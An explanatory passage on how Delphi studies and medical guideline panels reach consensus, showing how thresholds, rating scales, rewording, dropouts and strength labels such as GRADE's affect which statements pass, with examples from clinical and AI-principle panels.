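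Another choice is whether to remind participants of their earlier answers. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviews research on such choices, including a randomised experiment by Meijering and Tobi with experts on urban sustainability. Experts who saw their own earlier answers changed their ratings less often, but Meijering and Tobi could not establish any effect on the final consensus. Fewer changes need not mean less agreement, because reminders may prevent changes away from consensus as well as toward it.

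### Showing each group what the others think

A single average can hide a disagreement between groups such as patients and surgeons. Several medical teams have tested whether showing each group's ratings separately helps when developing core outcome sets. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) defines a core outcome set as the minimum that every clinical trial of a particular condition should measure and report. If all trials of a treatment measure the same outcomes, researchers can combine their results.

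*Core outcome set development* (Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey on surgery for oesophageal cancer. In the first round, 185 patients and 126 health professionals rated 67 items from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned members of each group to see either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings.

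*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) compares showing participants only their own group's ratings with showing them the ratings of several groups. According to Schifano and Niederberger, patients and professionals in these trials agreed more in the second round if they had seen both groups' ratings. A conference abstract on the trials, *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2015), reports that the type of feedback did not affect how many ratings people changed or by how much.

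These findings are consistent if the feedback affected the direction of the changes. Suppose a patient rates an outcome 6, and the average rating is 8 among patients and 4 among surgeons. A patient who sees only the patients' average may move to 7, and one who sees both averages may move to 5. Both have moved by one point, but only the second has moved closer to the surgeons' average.

Schifano and Niederberger also report that MacLennan and colleagues ran a randomised Delphi study with different kinds of feedback and did not find that separate feedback brings groups together. The evidence for this effect is therefore mixed. Even without this effect, separate feedback lets participants and organisers see which group objects to an item.

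### How the rating scale changes the list

Organisers of a Delphi study also choose the scale for rating support, which can affect the result as much as the threshold. Lange and colleagues analysed ratings from 87 patients, who each judged 19 possible goals of a knee replacement on three scales. The top answer was "main goal" on the three-point scale and "very important" on the five-point scale. On the nine-point scale, the researchers counted any rating from 7 to 9 as support.

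The table gives the number of goals that passed in the first survey.

| Share of patients who must support a goal | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

With a 75% threshold, the same patients endorsed 6 goals or 15, depending on the rating scale. For example, 93% supported greater strength as a goal on the nine-point scale, 79% on the three-point scale and 61% on the five-point scale. A reader who saw only the five-point scale's list might conclude that the patients disagreed about whether strength mattered.

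The gap may come from the scales' cutoffs and labels as well as their number of points. Support meant one answer out of five on one scale and three out of nine on another. The researchers told patients that a "main goal" was one without which the operation would have failed, which is more demanding than "important". The study surveyed patients without any feedback rounds, so it isolates the effect of measurement but does not show whether feedback would have narrowed the gap.

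De Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development*, randomly assigned first-round participants in a real Delphi study on skin damage caused by incontinence to a three-point or a nine-point scale. Schifano and Niederberger report that the nine-point scale again produced more consensus, and note that several of its points again counted as agreement, compared with one on the three-point scale.

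Even on a single scale, the same set of ratings can pass or fail depending on the agreement rule. Suppose 20 people rate the statement "Companies must publish safety test results before releasing an AI model". Five rate it 9, six rate it 8, four rate it 7, one rates it 5, two rate it 3 and two rate it 1.

| Definition of consensus | Result | Does the statement pass? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% rate it 7 to 9 | 75% | Yes |
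| The median is at least 7 | 8 | Yes |
| The mean is at least 7 | 6.7 | No |
| At least 75% rate it 7 to 9, and at most 15% rate it 1 to 3 | 75% and 20% | No |
| At least 90% rate it 7 to 9 | 75% | No |

The choice of definition also affects whether vague wording helps a statement pass. Suppose the organisers soften the statement to "Companies should be open about safety", and the four opponents now rate it 5 while everyone else's rating stays the same. The statement gains no supporters, but it now meets the definition that limits low ratings, and its mean rises to 7.3. The change makes no difference under the plain 75% rule, because a 5 counts no more than a 1.

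Softer wording can also lose supporters. Markmann and colleagues, whose work Schifano and Niederberger summarise, found that longer and more abstract statements were harder for Delphi participants to judge and led to more moderate ratings. If one person who rated the original statement 7 finds the new version empty and gives it a 6, support falls to 70% and the statement fails the 75% rule.

A high threshold favours abstract wording if a text needs only to avoid strong opposition, as under consensus without objection. But if a text needs a large share of high ratings, drafters may do better with a short, specific statement that most people like and a few oppose. However, Markmann and colleagues studied ratings of statements the organisers had written, not how drafters respond to a rule.

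### Testing what groups write

In most of these experiments, the researchers fixed the options in advance. Jurors could not propose a third verdict, and the students dividing £20 had to name exact shares. Neither group could respond to disagreement by choosing words that each side would read differently. The trial of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups with differing opinions, tested people's reactions to text, but it compared human and AI drafters rather than adoption rules.

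Researchers could test the effect of agreement rules directly by having groups of five draft a policy on police use of facial recognition, with half the groups deciding by simple majority and half by unanimity. Readers who did not know which rule a group had used would then judge whether its draft was compatible with both a ban and unrestricted use. To test for status-quo wording, the researchers could give some groups an existing policy to start from. Recordings of the discussions would show which disputed issues the groups had left out of their drafts.

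Such a study would need many participants because each group produces only one text. Suppose that half of the majority-rule groups and three quarters of the unanimity groups would write a vague rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 58 groups of five under each rule, or 580 people. Miller and Vanberg collected 684 usable proposals from 48 people, since a game about dividing £20 takes only a few minutes and the same people can play it again.

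## Delphi studies and the items that miss the threshold

Delphi organisers put written statements to a vote, and some publish the result for each one. Their studies therefore show more directly how a threshold affects text than games about dividing money do. A disputed statement can also disappear from a Delphi study without losing a vote.

### One study, round by round

Psychologists developed the standard intelligence tests mostly with Western, English-speaking people, so a low score can reflect an unfamiliar language or school system. McCabe, O'Donald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, asked 20 UK experts how to assess people from other backgrounds.

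In round 1, the experts described in their own words the barriers they met and the guidance they lacked. The researchers marked 268 passages in these answers, sorted them under 44 codes and wrote 32 statements from the resulting themes. A concern could drop out at this stage if few experts raised it or if the researchers merged it into a broader theme.

In round 2, the experts rated the statements on five-point scales. A statement passed if at least 85% of them chose one of the two highest ratings, and 13 statements passed. The experts voted again on the seven statements with 70% to 85% support, but not on the other 12.

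For round 3, each expert saw the group's ratings, their own earlier rating and the other experts' comments. Three of the seven statements then passed and four failed, so the final list contained 16 of the original 32.

Most of the published percentages are consistent with 19 voters in round 2 and 17 in round 3. If those numbers are right, three statements that finished on 82%, including a call to employ more psychologists from ethnically diverse backgrounds, missed the threshold by one vote. Another six were one vote short of reaching round 3.

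The cutoffs also separated two related statements about IQ. In round 3, 94% of the experts endorsed the more general one, that policy should stop requiring a definite IQ score and rely on a fuller account of the person's difficulties, and it passed. The more specific one was that clinicians can diagnose intellectual disability without a definitive score if the person is failing to cope with the intellectual demands of their environment. It got 68% in round 2 and went no further. An expert could consistently accept the first and reject the second, for instance by wanting policy to change before practice does. But the general statement had also missed the threshold in round 2, when the two were only one to three votes apart. Under the rule for re-voting, that small difference gave only the general statement a second vote.

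The experts had complained in round 1 that existing guidance was vague. But a statement that guidance should explain in more detail what "clinical judgement" means failed, with only 70% support.

### Where the first list comes from

Few organisers begin with open questions alone, as McCabe and colleagues did. Schifano and Niederberger reviewed 287 health studies and found that only 22% did so, while most of the others had experts react to ready-made statements from the start. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, compared 12 earlier reviews and found that organisers took items from existing literature in 36% to 70% of studies, depending on the review. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, recommend open questions in the first round so that researchers do not impose their own views.

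A list built from the literature is likely to repeat accepted language before anyone votes. To develop *FUTURE-AI*, a well-known set of principles for medical AI, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) reviewed what publications often cite as essential for trustworthy AI and grouped it under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. They then drafted recommendations under these headings and put them through seven rounds of expert feedback. The consortium, which grew to 117 experts from 50 countries, ended with 30 recommendations. The six headings came from the literature review, though later votes may have changed the recommendations under them.

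Participants can usually challenge a ready-made list by writing comments, but organisers decide what to do with those comments. Schifano and Niederberger found that 62% of studies did not report how researchers analysed open answers, or 68% excluding the 26 studies to which the question did not apply. When a study does not report this, readers cannot tell whether the organisers set a comment aside because it was rare, unclear or unwelcome.

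### Rewording between votes

Many organisers rewrite statements that fail and put them to another vote. This can raise agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a panel of 100, with an 80% threshold, votes on the statement "Developers must publish a full list of their training data within 30 days of release". Sixty people accept it, 15 object only to the deadline, 10 would accept a summary but not a full list, and 15 oppose any such duty. Removing the deadline raises support to 75%, and replacing the full list with a summary raises it to 85%, so the statement passes. A reader who sees only the final version and its 85% support cannot tell that most of the panel would have accepted a stricter duty.

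A real panel failed to agree on a similar duty. In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* (2026), 27 experts rated 63 items, and 55 passed an 80% threshold. One of the eight that failed concerned publicly disclosing which databases and statistical methods developers had used to train and validate an AI system. Six experts could block an item. Eight of the 27 worked for technology companies, though this does not show how they voted.

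Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, measured how many failed statements pass after a revision. They randomly divided 50 experts into two groups, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. People revised the failed statements for one group. For the other, an AI system drafted the revisions and two researchers checked them. With a 75% threshold, the number of statements that passed rose from 20 to 26 in the first group and from 13 to 24 in the second.

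Neither group voted again on the original wording, so some of the rise may come from second thoughts or from the feedback between rounds. It is also unclear how much of the new wording was vaguer. The AI system added explanations and citations, which may have cleared up real misunderstandings. But in three cases a reviewer deleted a sentence beginning with "However" from the system's draft as unnecessary, which removed a qualification. Rewording did not resolve every disagreement, and the statements that failed twice typically concerned contentious or speculative issues with little evidence.

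Rewording can also make a statement more specific. In *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use*, Onwuharine, Clark and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists when patients having a prostate scan should receive an injection of contrast dye. The radiologists voted on a rule based on image quality, which they score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Between rounds, the researchers split the rule into three and replaced "consider" with a definite instruction.

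| Round | Rule | Agree | Disagree | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Consider dye if quality is 3 or lower | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 3 | Quality 1 or 2: give dye or consider repeating the scan | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 3 | Quality 3: give dye | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 3 | Quality 4 or 5: do not give dye | 8 | 3 | 73% |

All four versions passed the study's 70% threshold. A proposal to scan the whole body because of unexplained pain failed in round 2. It passed with 8 votes out of 11 after the researchers narrowed it to persistent, localised pain, which excluded cases that had worried some radiologists, such as non-specific back pain. Limiting when a rule applies can win votes that adding a duty would lose.

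Some organisers ask the panel directly which words to remove. Sun, Hossain and Harris (2025), in *Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics*, asked experts to improve a European Commission definition of AI. Of the 63 people in the second round, 67% wanted to delete "given a complex goal" and 57% wanted to delete "perceiving their environment". Just over half wanted to remove terms that make AI sound human, a category in which earlier participants had put "reasoning" and "deciding". All of these deletions met the organisers' unusually low threshold of 50%. A 75% threshold would have kept all the old words, as voting theory predicts when the vote is on changing an existing text. Sun and colleagues then wrote a new definition from the results but do not report a vote on it.

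### Experts who drop out

In the contrast-dye study, support for using dye on poor scans rose from 71% in round 2 (10 of 14 radiologists) to 91% in round 3 (10 of 11), but the number of supporters didn't change. Readers can't tell from the published votes whether the new wording won people over or three of the four opponents left.

Delphi panels often lose members between rounds. Schifano and Niederberger found that panels were on average 19% smaller in the last round than in the first when organisers did not enlarge them. Suppose 28 of 40 experts, or 70%, support a statement. If six opponents and two supporters leave, 26 of the remaining 32 support it, or 81%. The statement now passes a 75% threshold, although nobody has changed their mind. If supporters and opponents leave at the same rate, support stays at 70%.

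Researchers often suspect that dissenters leave Delphi studies at a higher rate than other participants. Sinha and colleagues write that people with minority opinions "may be more likely to drop out", and Schifano and Niederberger quote a similar suspicion from Gargon and colleagues. Neither review measured the opinions of those who left. Attrition itself can be hard to determine, since only 6 of the 15 studies that Sinha and colleagues examined reported what proportion of participants completed every round.

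Onwuharine and colleagues compared the 14 radiologists who continued after round 1 with the seven who did not, and found no consistent pattern in seniority, specialty, experience, workload or region. This is weak evidence against the suspicion, because seven people are too few to reveal a moderate difference. The comparison also did not include opinions about contrast dye, which can differ between radiologists with the same job and experience. The later rounds were anonymous, so the researchers could not study who left after round 2.

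A better test would compare the first-round ratings of people who left with those of people who stayed. Organisers can do this by giving each participant a code that links their answers across rounds without revealing their name. They can also reduce the problem by inviting all the experts to every round, including those who missed the previous one. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, which Schifano and Niederberger describe, the response rate was 61% with this approach and 46% when organisers invited only those who had answered the previous round.

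Participants can also skip individual questions. In the study of RNA medicines, one revised statement about safety monitoring passed with 12 votes out of 16, exactly 75%. The group had 25 members, so fewer than half endorsed it.

### Who is on the panel

Organisers also choose who votes. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, 78% of studies selected experts deliberately, 29% asked participants to recruit others, and only 2% drew at random from defined groups (some studies used more than one method). Colleagues often share training and opinions, so recruiting through them can make a panel more uniform. Schifano and Niederberger note that uniform panels generally agree on more items than mixed ones.

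Panel selection can be biased by more than convenience. Kepp and colleagues warned in 2024 about panels of like-minded experts, and *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* (Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini, 2026) lists the intentional exclusion of dissenting views among the biases of Delphi studies. Nasa and colleagues consider a skewed panel more harmful in a Delphi study than in an ordinary survey, because readers treat the result as a recommendation.

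When panels are small, even an unbiased selection of experts can greatly affect which statements pass. Nello and colleagues randomly split their 50 experts into two groups of 25, balanced by profession. Before any revision, the first group passed 20 of the 28 statements and the second passed 13. The second group gave somewhat lower ratings, averaging 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.2. If the organisers had recruited only one of these groups, the outcome for a quarter of the statements would have depended on which group they chose.

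### What happens to the failures

Schifano and Niederberger found that 81% of studies defined consensus as percentage agreement. Thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%, the same median as in an earlier review by Diamond and colleagues (2014). In 61% of studies, the published article did not make clear when the organisers had chosen their definition. This matters because organisers who choose a threshold after seeing the votes can choose which statements pass.

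These reviews do not count how many studies publish the items that failed. The nearest figures come from Sinha and colleagues, who reviewed 15 studies of what clinical trials should measure. Eight published the group's rating for every item in the final round, and seven also published how the ratings were distributed. None published the results for every item in every round, so readers could not fully trace how support for items had changed. Niederberger and Spranger add that up to 40% of a panel may disagree with the published result, depending on how consensus is defined, and that it remains unclear who these people are and what they think.

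In 2026, McCabe and colleagues printed all 16 failed statements with their final percentages and called them areas of divergence. A reader who thinks the 85% threshold is too strict can see that 19 statements would have passed at 80%. The list omits the round 2 results for the seven statements that went to a second vote, so it doesn't show how much the feedback changed their results.

For *Expert consensus on neuro‐musculoskeletal functional reconstruction for post‐stroke spastic hemiplegia* (2026), Wen, Wang and colleagues used a panel of 39 to write advice on treating stiff and weak limbs after a stroke. An item passed if at least 80% of voters rated it 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3. With all 39 voting, six members who rated an item 1 to 3 could block it even if the other 33 supported it. The team revised failed items and excluded any that failed a second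 vote. Wen and colleagues disclose that the file with the votes on each item was no longer available when they assembled the article, so readers cannot learn how close the excluded items came to passing or how narrowly the others passed.

Other organisers fall between these two. *European Delphi consensus on specific training, implementation requirements, and clinical use*, a study of robotic surgery, had a rule to drop items that stayed below 50% in two rounds. After the third round, the organisers could exclude or describe the items that still missed the threshold.

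Nasa and colleagues argue that organisers should report disagreement as rigorously as agreement. In their view, an item that repeatedly misses the threshold is a sign of genuine disagreement among experts, often where the evidence is most uncertain and further research would be most useful. Deleting the item hides that disagreement from the people who might do the research.

An item can miss the threshold without being disputed, because the experts may have found it badly worded or less important than the others. In the study by McCabe and colleagues, only 21% agreed that trainee psychologists should not carry out these assessments. The panel was close to agreeing that trainees may do them if most of the others rejected the statement, but it was undecided if most chose the middle of the scale. The percentage alone doesn't show which was the case, so organisers who want to report disagreement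 need to publish the full distribution of ratings. Repeated votes also show whether a division is stable, but only 9% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review used stable answers as a reason to stop voting.

### A Delphi study that produced AI principles

*Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care* (Sonnenberg, Wiljer and colleagues, 2026) presents ten principles, developed through a Delphi study, for people who use AI in medicine or medical training. The researchers drafted the principles with conference participants and focus groups, then held two rounds of voting. In the first round, 58 of 61 statements passed a 70% threshold, but the researchers still revised every statement in response to comments. All ten revised principles passed in the second round.

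Sonnenberg and colleagues publish four successive versions of the first principle.

| Stage | Opening claim | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| After two conferences | Curating information is a "personal responsibility" | Handle information with care and use AI in ways that promote fairness |
| After focus groups | Responsible AI is a "professional duty" | Keep up your knowledge, follow your organisation's policies, promote appropriate tools and refine their performance |
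| After the first vote | Responsible AI use is an "individual and collective duty" | Individuals, teams and institutions set expectations, develop policies and review tools; individuals apply best practices and help refine policies |
| After the second vote | The same | The shared tasks remain; individuals stay informed about guidelines |

By the final version, individual doctors no longer have to refine the performance of AI tools, apply best practices or help improve policies. Institutions, which earlier versions mentioned only as a source of policies, now have duties of their own. The principle became looser for doctors but more demanding for institutions, so it is not a clear case of growing vagueness.

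The threshold probably didn't cause these changes, because nearly every statement had already passed when the researchers made the largest ones. They were responding to comments, many of which asked for clearer accountability. They also decided against adding extensive examples and cross-references, and put practical scenarios in a separate toolkit. In this study, they kept such specifics out of the text so that the principles would stay clear and durable, which had nothing to do with the vote.

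The study's attrition is harder to dismiss. Of the 242 people who started the first survey, 120 finished it. The researchers invited 103 who had expressed interest to the second survey, and 75 completed it. After the first round, 110 of 124 people agreed that the draft set out what professionals should do about AI, and after the second, 72 of 75 agreed that the final version did. If the 75 had been a random sample of the earlier group and had kept their opinions, about eight would have withheld agreement, rather than three. Either the revisions persuaded some doubters, or doubters were less likely to return.

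Sonnenberg and colleagues accept that the apparent agreement may reflect "convergence on least-objectionable wording". Readers have little way to check this, because the article does not identify the three statements that missed the threshold in the first round or give the votes for each of the ten principles in the second. Some participants doubted that the principles needed separate entries on reducing bias in use and on building equity into AI systems. Both entries were kept, but a reader cannot tell how many participants had doubts.

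## Medical guideline panels and the strength of recommendations

Panels that write medical guidelines can adopt a recommendation and label it weak, whereas in most Delphi studies a statement either passes or fails. Panel members who disagree about a treatment can then compromise on how strongly to recommend it and keep the wording precise.

### Direction and strength

GRADE is the most widely used system for grading medical recommendations. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) promoted it in *GRADE*, arguing that ignoring the quality of evidence can lead to misguided advice. A panel using the system decides whether to recommend for or against each treatment, and whether that recommendation is strong or weak. The strength reflects the panel's confidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. It depends on the certainty of the evidence, but also on costs and differences in patients' preferences.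 The *European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on visual impairment in stroke* uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones.

*Use of GRADE grid to reach decisions on clinical practice guidelines* (Jaeschke, Guyatt and colleagues, 2008) describes the practical consequences of labelling a recommendation strong or weak. If it is strong, most patients should get the treatment, and a doctor who decides otherwise should record why. If it is weak, doctors should look at the evidence themselves and discuss it with the patient, since many patients would reasonably decline.

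A weak recommendation allows incompatible actions, as vague wording does. But unlike a phrase such as "appropriate treatment", it specifies the treatment and the patients, and it shows readers which option the panel preferred and that the panel had doubts.

### A two-step vote

Jaeschke and colleagues describe how the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a group of more than 50 experts from over 10 countries, wrote its 2008 guideline on severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The experts disagreed mainly about how strong particular recommendations should be. On disputed questions, panels of about 20 of them voted anonymously, choosing one of five answers from "definitely do it" to "definitely don't do it". The campaign then applied two tests:

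1. To recommend a treatment, at least 50% must favour it and fewer than 20% must prefer the alternative. Otherwise the panel makes no recommendation.
2. To call the recommendation strong, at least 70% must endorse it as strong. Otherwise it is weak.

Suppose that 11 of 20 panel members favour a drug, six are undecided and three oppose it. With 55% in favour and 15% against, the panel makes a weak recommendation. Under a single 75% threshold, it would make no recommendation.

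The rule is lenient only when many members are undecided. If one undecided member joins the opponents, they reach 20% and block the recommendation. When every member takes a side, keeping opposition below 20% requires more than 80% support, which is stricter than most Delphi thresholds.

Jaeschke and colleagues published four of the campaign's votes.

| Treatment | Definitely do | Probably do | Neutral | Probably don't | Definitely don't | Result under the rule |
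|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activated protein C for septic shock with a high risk of death | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weak, in favour |
| Steroids when other treatment fails to raise blood pressure | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Weak, in favour |
| Steroids when other treatment works | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | None |
| Preventive antibiotics for patients on ventilators | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 | None |

The campaign had argued at a meeting and then by email about whether its recommendation on activated protein C should be strong. The vote ended the dispute, and the whole panel accepted the weak recommendation. *Moxibustion therapy on myofascial pain syndrome*, a guideline on a traditional Chinese heat treatment, uses the same five answers but returns an item for more discussion unless 75% of experts choose the same one. Of the 22 sepsis experts, 21 favoured the drug but only 15 (68%) chose "probably do it",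 so this rule would have required more discussion.

The steroid recommendations became weaker between draft and adoption. A subcommittee had proposed two strong recommendations, one to give steroids when other treatment failed and one to withhold them when it worked. Other members objected that nobody could define precisely which patients had responded to treatment. Only 5 of 21 voters wanted a strong recommendation to give steroids, and only 4 wanted a strong one to withhold them. Both proposals would also have failed under a simple majority rule, so the 70% threshold did not cause the weakening.

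A strict reading of the rule allows no recommendation when other treatment works, because 5 of 21 members (24%) preferred to give steroids. Jaeschke and colleagues still describe the steroid votes as a clear preference for weak recommendations. The panel may have used the numbers more as a guide to its opinion than as a strict test.

The panel split evenly on preventive antibiotics and made no recommendation. The European stroke guideline's grading table instead assigns a weak recommendation against a treatment when benefits and harms are closely balanced or uncertain. This convention favours existing practice when the treatment is new.

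Other groups have adopted the sepsis campaign's percentages. *A protocol of Chinese expert consensuses for the management of health risk* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023), which plans advice on preventing 15 diseases, uses them. Writers of AI principles could too. A group divided over whether developers must publish safety tests could adopt "we suggest that developers publish their safety tests" and report the vote, instead of settling for "developers should be transparent". But a weak AI principle may leave the choice to a company that would rather not publish, whereas a weak medical recommendation leaves it to a doctor and a patient, who usually both want the patient to get better.

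### What doctors do with weak recommendations

In *Evidence-informed language*, Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked 1,620 doctors and medical students in German-speaking countries how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat after reading each type of recommendation. On average, they said they would treat 88 after a strong recommendation in favour and 46 after a weak one.

Answers to the weak recommendation varied widely. Most doctors would treat between 30 and 80 of the 100 patients, and about a quarter of all respondents felt they couldn't give a number. GRADE's designers expect treatment to vary after a weak recommendation because patients differ. But everyone in the survey answered about the same hypothetical patients, so the spread came from differences between the respondents. Two doctors could follow the same recommendation and treat very different numbers of people.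 The survey measured intentions in a self-selected sample, and real decisions would also depend on the patient.

Vague wording also affects whether doctors follow a recommendation. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites research by Grol and colleagues, who found that Dutch family doctors followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because panels write vaguely about harder decisions. An experiment avoided that problem by giving doctors either specific or vague guidelines, along with descriptions of patients with back pain. Doctors given specific guidelines ordered more appropriate nerve and muscle tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, than those given vague guidelines.

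A panel can make a weak recommendation more useful by specifying which patients it covers. Griebenow and colleagues suggest describing the patients most likely to benefit, because adding phrases such as "selected patients" did little to narrow the range of answers in their survey.

### Telling doubt from division

A weak label does not show whether members were individually unsure or firmly disagreed with each other. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles developed in the 1980s, distinguishes these cases. Panel members, typically nine, rate a treatment for a precisely described type of patient from 1 (harms far outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits far outweigh harms). They rate it privately, meet to discuss it, and then rate it privately again (Roberts, Carter and colleagues, 2023, *Committee experiences of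 using formal consensus in healthcare guidelines*). The moderator does not press them to agree.

A treatment is appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if the panel disagrees, the treatment counts as uncertain whatever the median. For a panel of nine, disagreement usually means that at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

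| State of the panel | Ratings | Median | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad support | 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |
| Everyone unsure | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | Uncertain, without disagreement |
| Two equal camps | 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 5 | Uncertain, with disagreement |
| Six for, three against | 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | Uncertain, with disagreement |

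The unsure panel and the evenly split panel have the same median, but they need different help. Better evidence might settle the unsure panel's doubts. Members of the split panel may already know the evidence but weigh the risks differently, and they have more reason to look for wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

Some guidelines merge the two cases. *Treatment of pediatric flatfoot* labels 50% to 74% agreement "neutral", although a panel with 60% in favour and 40% firmly opposed is divided. It does state that "no consensus" does not mean that a treatment is unsafe. Even with the RAND/UCLA method, readers learn about a split only if the panel publishes the disagreement flag along with the category.

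### Printing the vote beside the recommendation

German medical societies print the level of agreement next to each recommendation. *Initial surgical management of injuries to the upper extremities* (Berk, Könsgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in a national guideline on severe injuries. Each participating organisation, including one for patients, cast a single anonymous vote on both the wording and the strength of a recommendation. Agreement above 95% counts as "strong consensus", and agreement above 75% counts as "consensus". A recommendation with more than 50% and up to 75% agreement goes back for revision. If an adopted recommendation has 95% agreement or less, the accompanying text must explain the diverging views.

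Readers can therefore see the certainty of the evidence, the strength of the advice and the level of agreement separately. All five recommendations on arm injuries received 100% agreement but differ greatly in other ways, as the three below show.

| Recommendation | Certainty of evidence | Strength | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider deciding patient by patient when to operate on broken long bones in the arm | Moderate | Open ("consider") | 100% |
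| Try to save a badly injured arm if its severity score is below 7 | Moderate | Medium ("should") | 100% |
| Restore blood flow after an artery injury in the upper arm as early as possible | Very low | Medium ("should") | 100% |

The loose wording of the advice on broken bones may accurately reflect the evidence, even though it looks like a typical product of compromise, since hardly anyone could object to considering each patient individually. The main study behind the advice, which covered 2,664 patients, found that whether surgeons operated on the first day or later probably made little or no difference to the length of hospital stay. The advice on saving an arm has an exact cutoff and won the same unanimous support.

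The German panel excludes abstentions from its percentages, so a printed percentage may not show how many people did not vote, as with skipped questions in a Delphi study. In the trauma guideline, members with a moderate conflict of interest had to abstain. That is a good reason to exclude them from the calculation, but readers need to know how many there were. This is hard to find out for many German guidelines. According to *Management of financial conflicts of interests in clinical practice guidelines in Germany*, 47 of 67 guidelines had no rule on abstaining because of such conflicts, and only one documented complete abstentions on the recommendations concerned.

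Other panels disclose disagreement differently. *Infection prevention and control of Candida auris in pediatric settings*, which advises hospitals on a drug-resistant fungus, reports the level of agreement for every recommendation and labels those with 51% to just under 80% "majority opinion". Under the *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol*, for a guideline on a swallowing disorder, the panel will document any issue on which fewer than 80% of its members agree. In *Making useful clinical guidelines*, a European radiology society allows up to three versions of a statement. If none reaches 80% agreement, the panel may discuss the statement in the guideline but not recommend it. Nobody seems to have counted how often guidelines publish votes or minority opinions, so these examples may be more open than most.

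### Does the need to agree weaken recommendations?

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health held consensus conferences on disputed medical questions. A panel heard evidence in public and wrote a joint statement within a day or so. Critics called the statements bland because they tended to repeat what most specialists already accepted. But the tight schedule may have contributed to this, and no parallel panels wrote statements under majority rule for comparison.

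One of the British guideline committee members interviewed by Roberts and colleagues made a similar complaint, saying that a formal consensus exercise had produced "a set of bland statements" about long-accepted practice. The member gave two reasons that had little to do with voting: the organisers had taken the statements from existing guidelines, and the committee had not disagreed much to begin with.

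Panels can also win votes simply by weakening a recommendation. In the German guidelines, "use" marks a strong recommendation, "should use" a medium one and "consider using" an open one. Delegates can change the strength in discussion before they vote, and a delegate who would reject "use" may accept "consider using". The final vote percentages do not show how often this happens.

Panels can remove text even after it has passed the vote. In the first survey for *Use of basal insulin in the management of adults*, a diabetes guideline for the Asia-Pacific region, only 5 of 16 recommendations and qualifying statements won more than 75% support. The organisers revised the text, and everything in the second survey passed. They then removed the qualifying statement attached to the first recommendation.

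Panels can also apply a threshold before anyone writes a recommendation. According to *Methodology of the Updated and Expanded Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* (Loveys, Tavender and colleagues, 2025), the experts updating advice on a lung infection in infants needed 80% agreement on which topics, questions and outcomes to cover, as well as on the recommendations. A minority of just over 20% could therefore prevent a question from being considered.

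The best evidence against a general weakening effect is that panels often make strong recommendations on poor evidence. Alexander and colleagues (2014) found that more than half of the strong recommendations in the World Health Organization guidelines they examined rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 7,582 recommendations from 23 US medical societies. Of the 2,303 strong recommendations, 73% rested on evidence that the societies had not rated as strong, and about 40% rested on weak evidence or on no rated evidence.

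GRADE allows strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence in some situations. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* gives as examples a serious threat to health and a choice between two similar treatments when one is clearly safer or cheaper. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* analyzed a set of national guidelines and matched most such recommendations to a situation that GRADE accepts, but none of the guidelines had explicitly given this justification.

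Panels that require everyone to agree can still make strong recommendations. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence* describes how a consortium developed guidance on meningococcal disease. The consortium decided that all its members should take part in weighing benefits and harms and agree on the result, and it made a strong recommendation on one question despite very low-quality evidence.

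Qureshi and colleagues found that guidelines written jointly by several societies made recommendations stronger than their evidence more often than guidelines from a single society did. This is only a hint that bringing in more parties does not weaken recommendations, because joint guidelines may cover different subjects.

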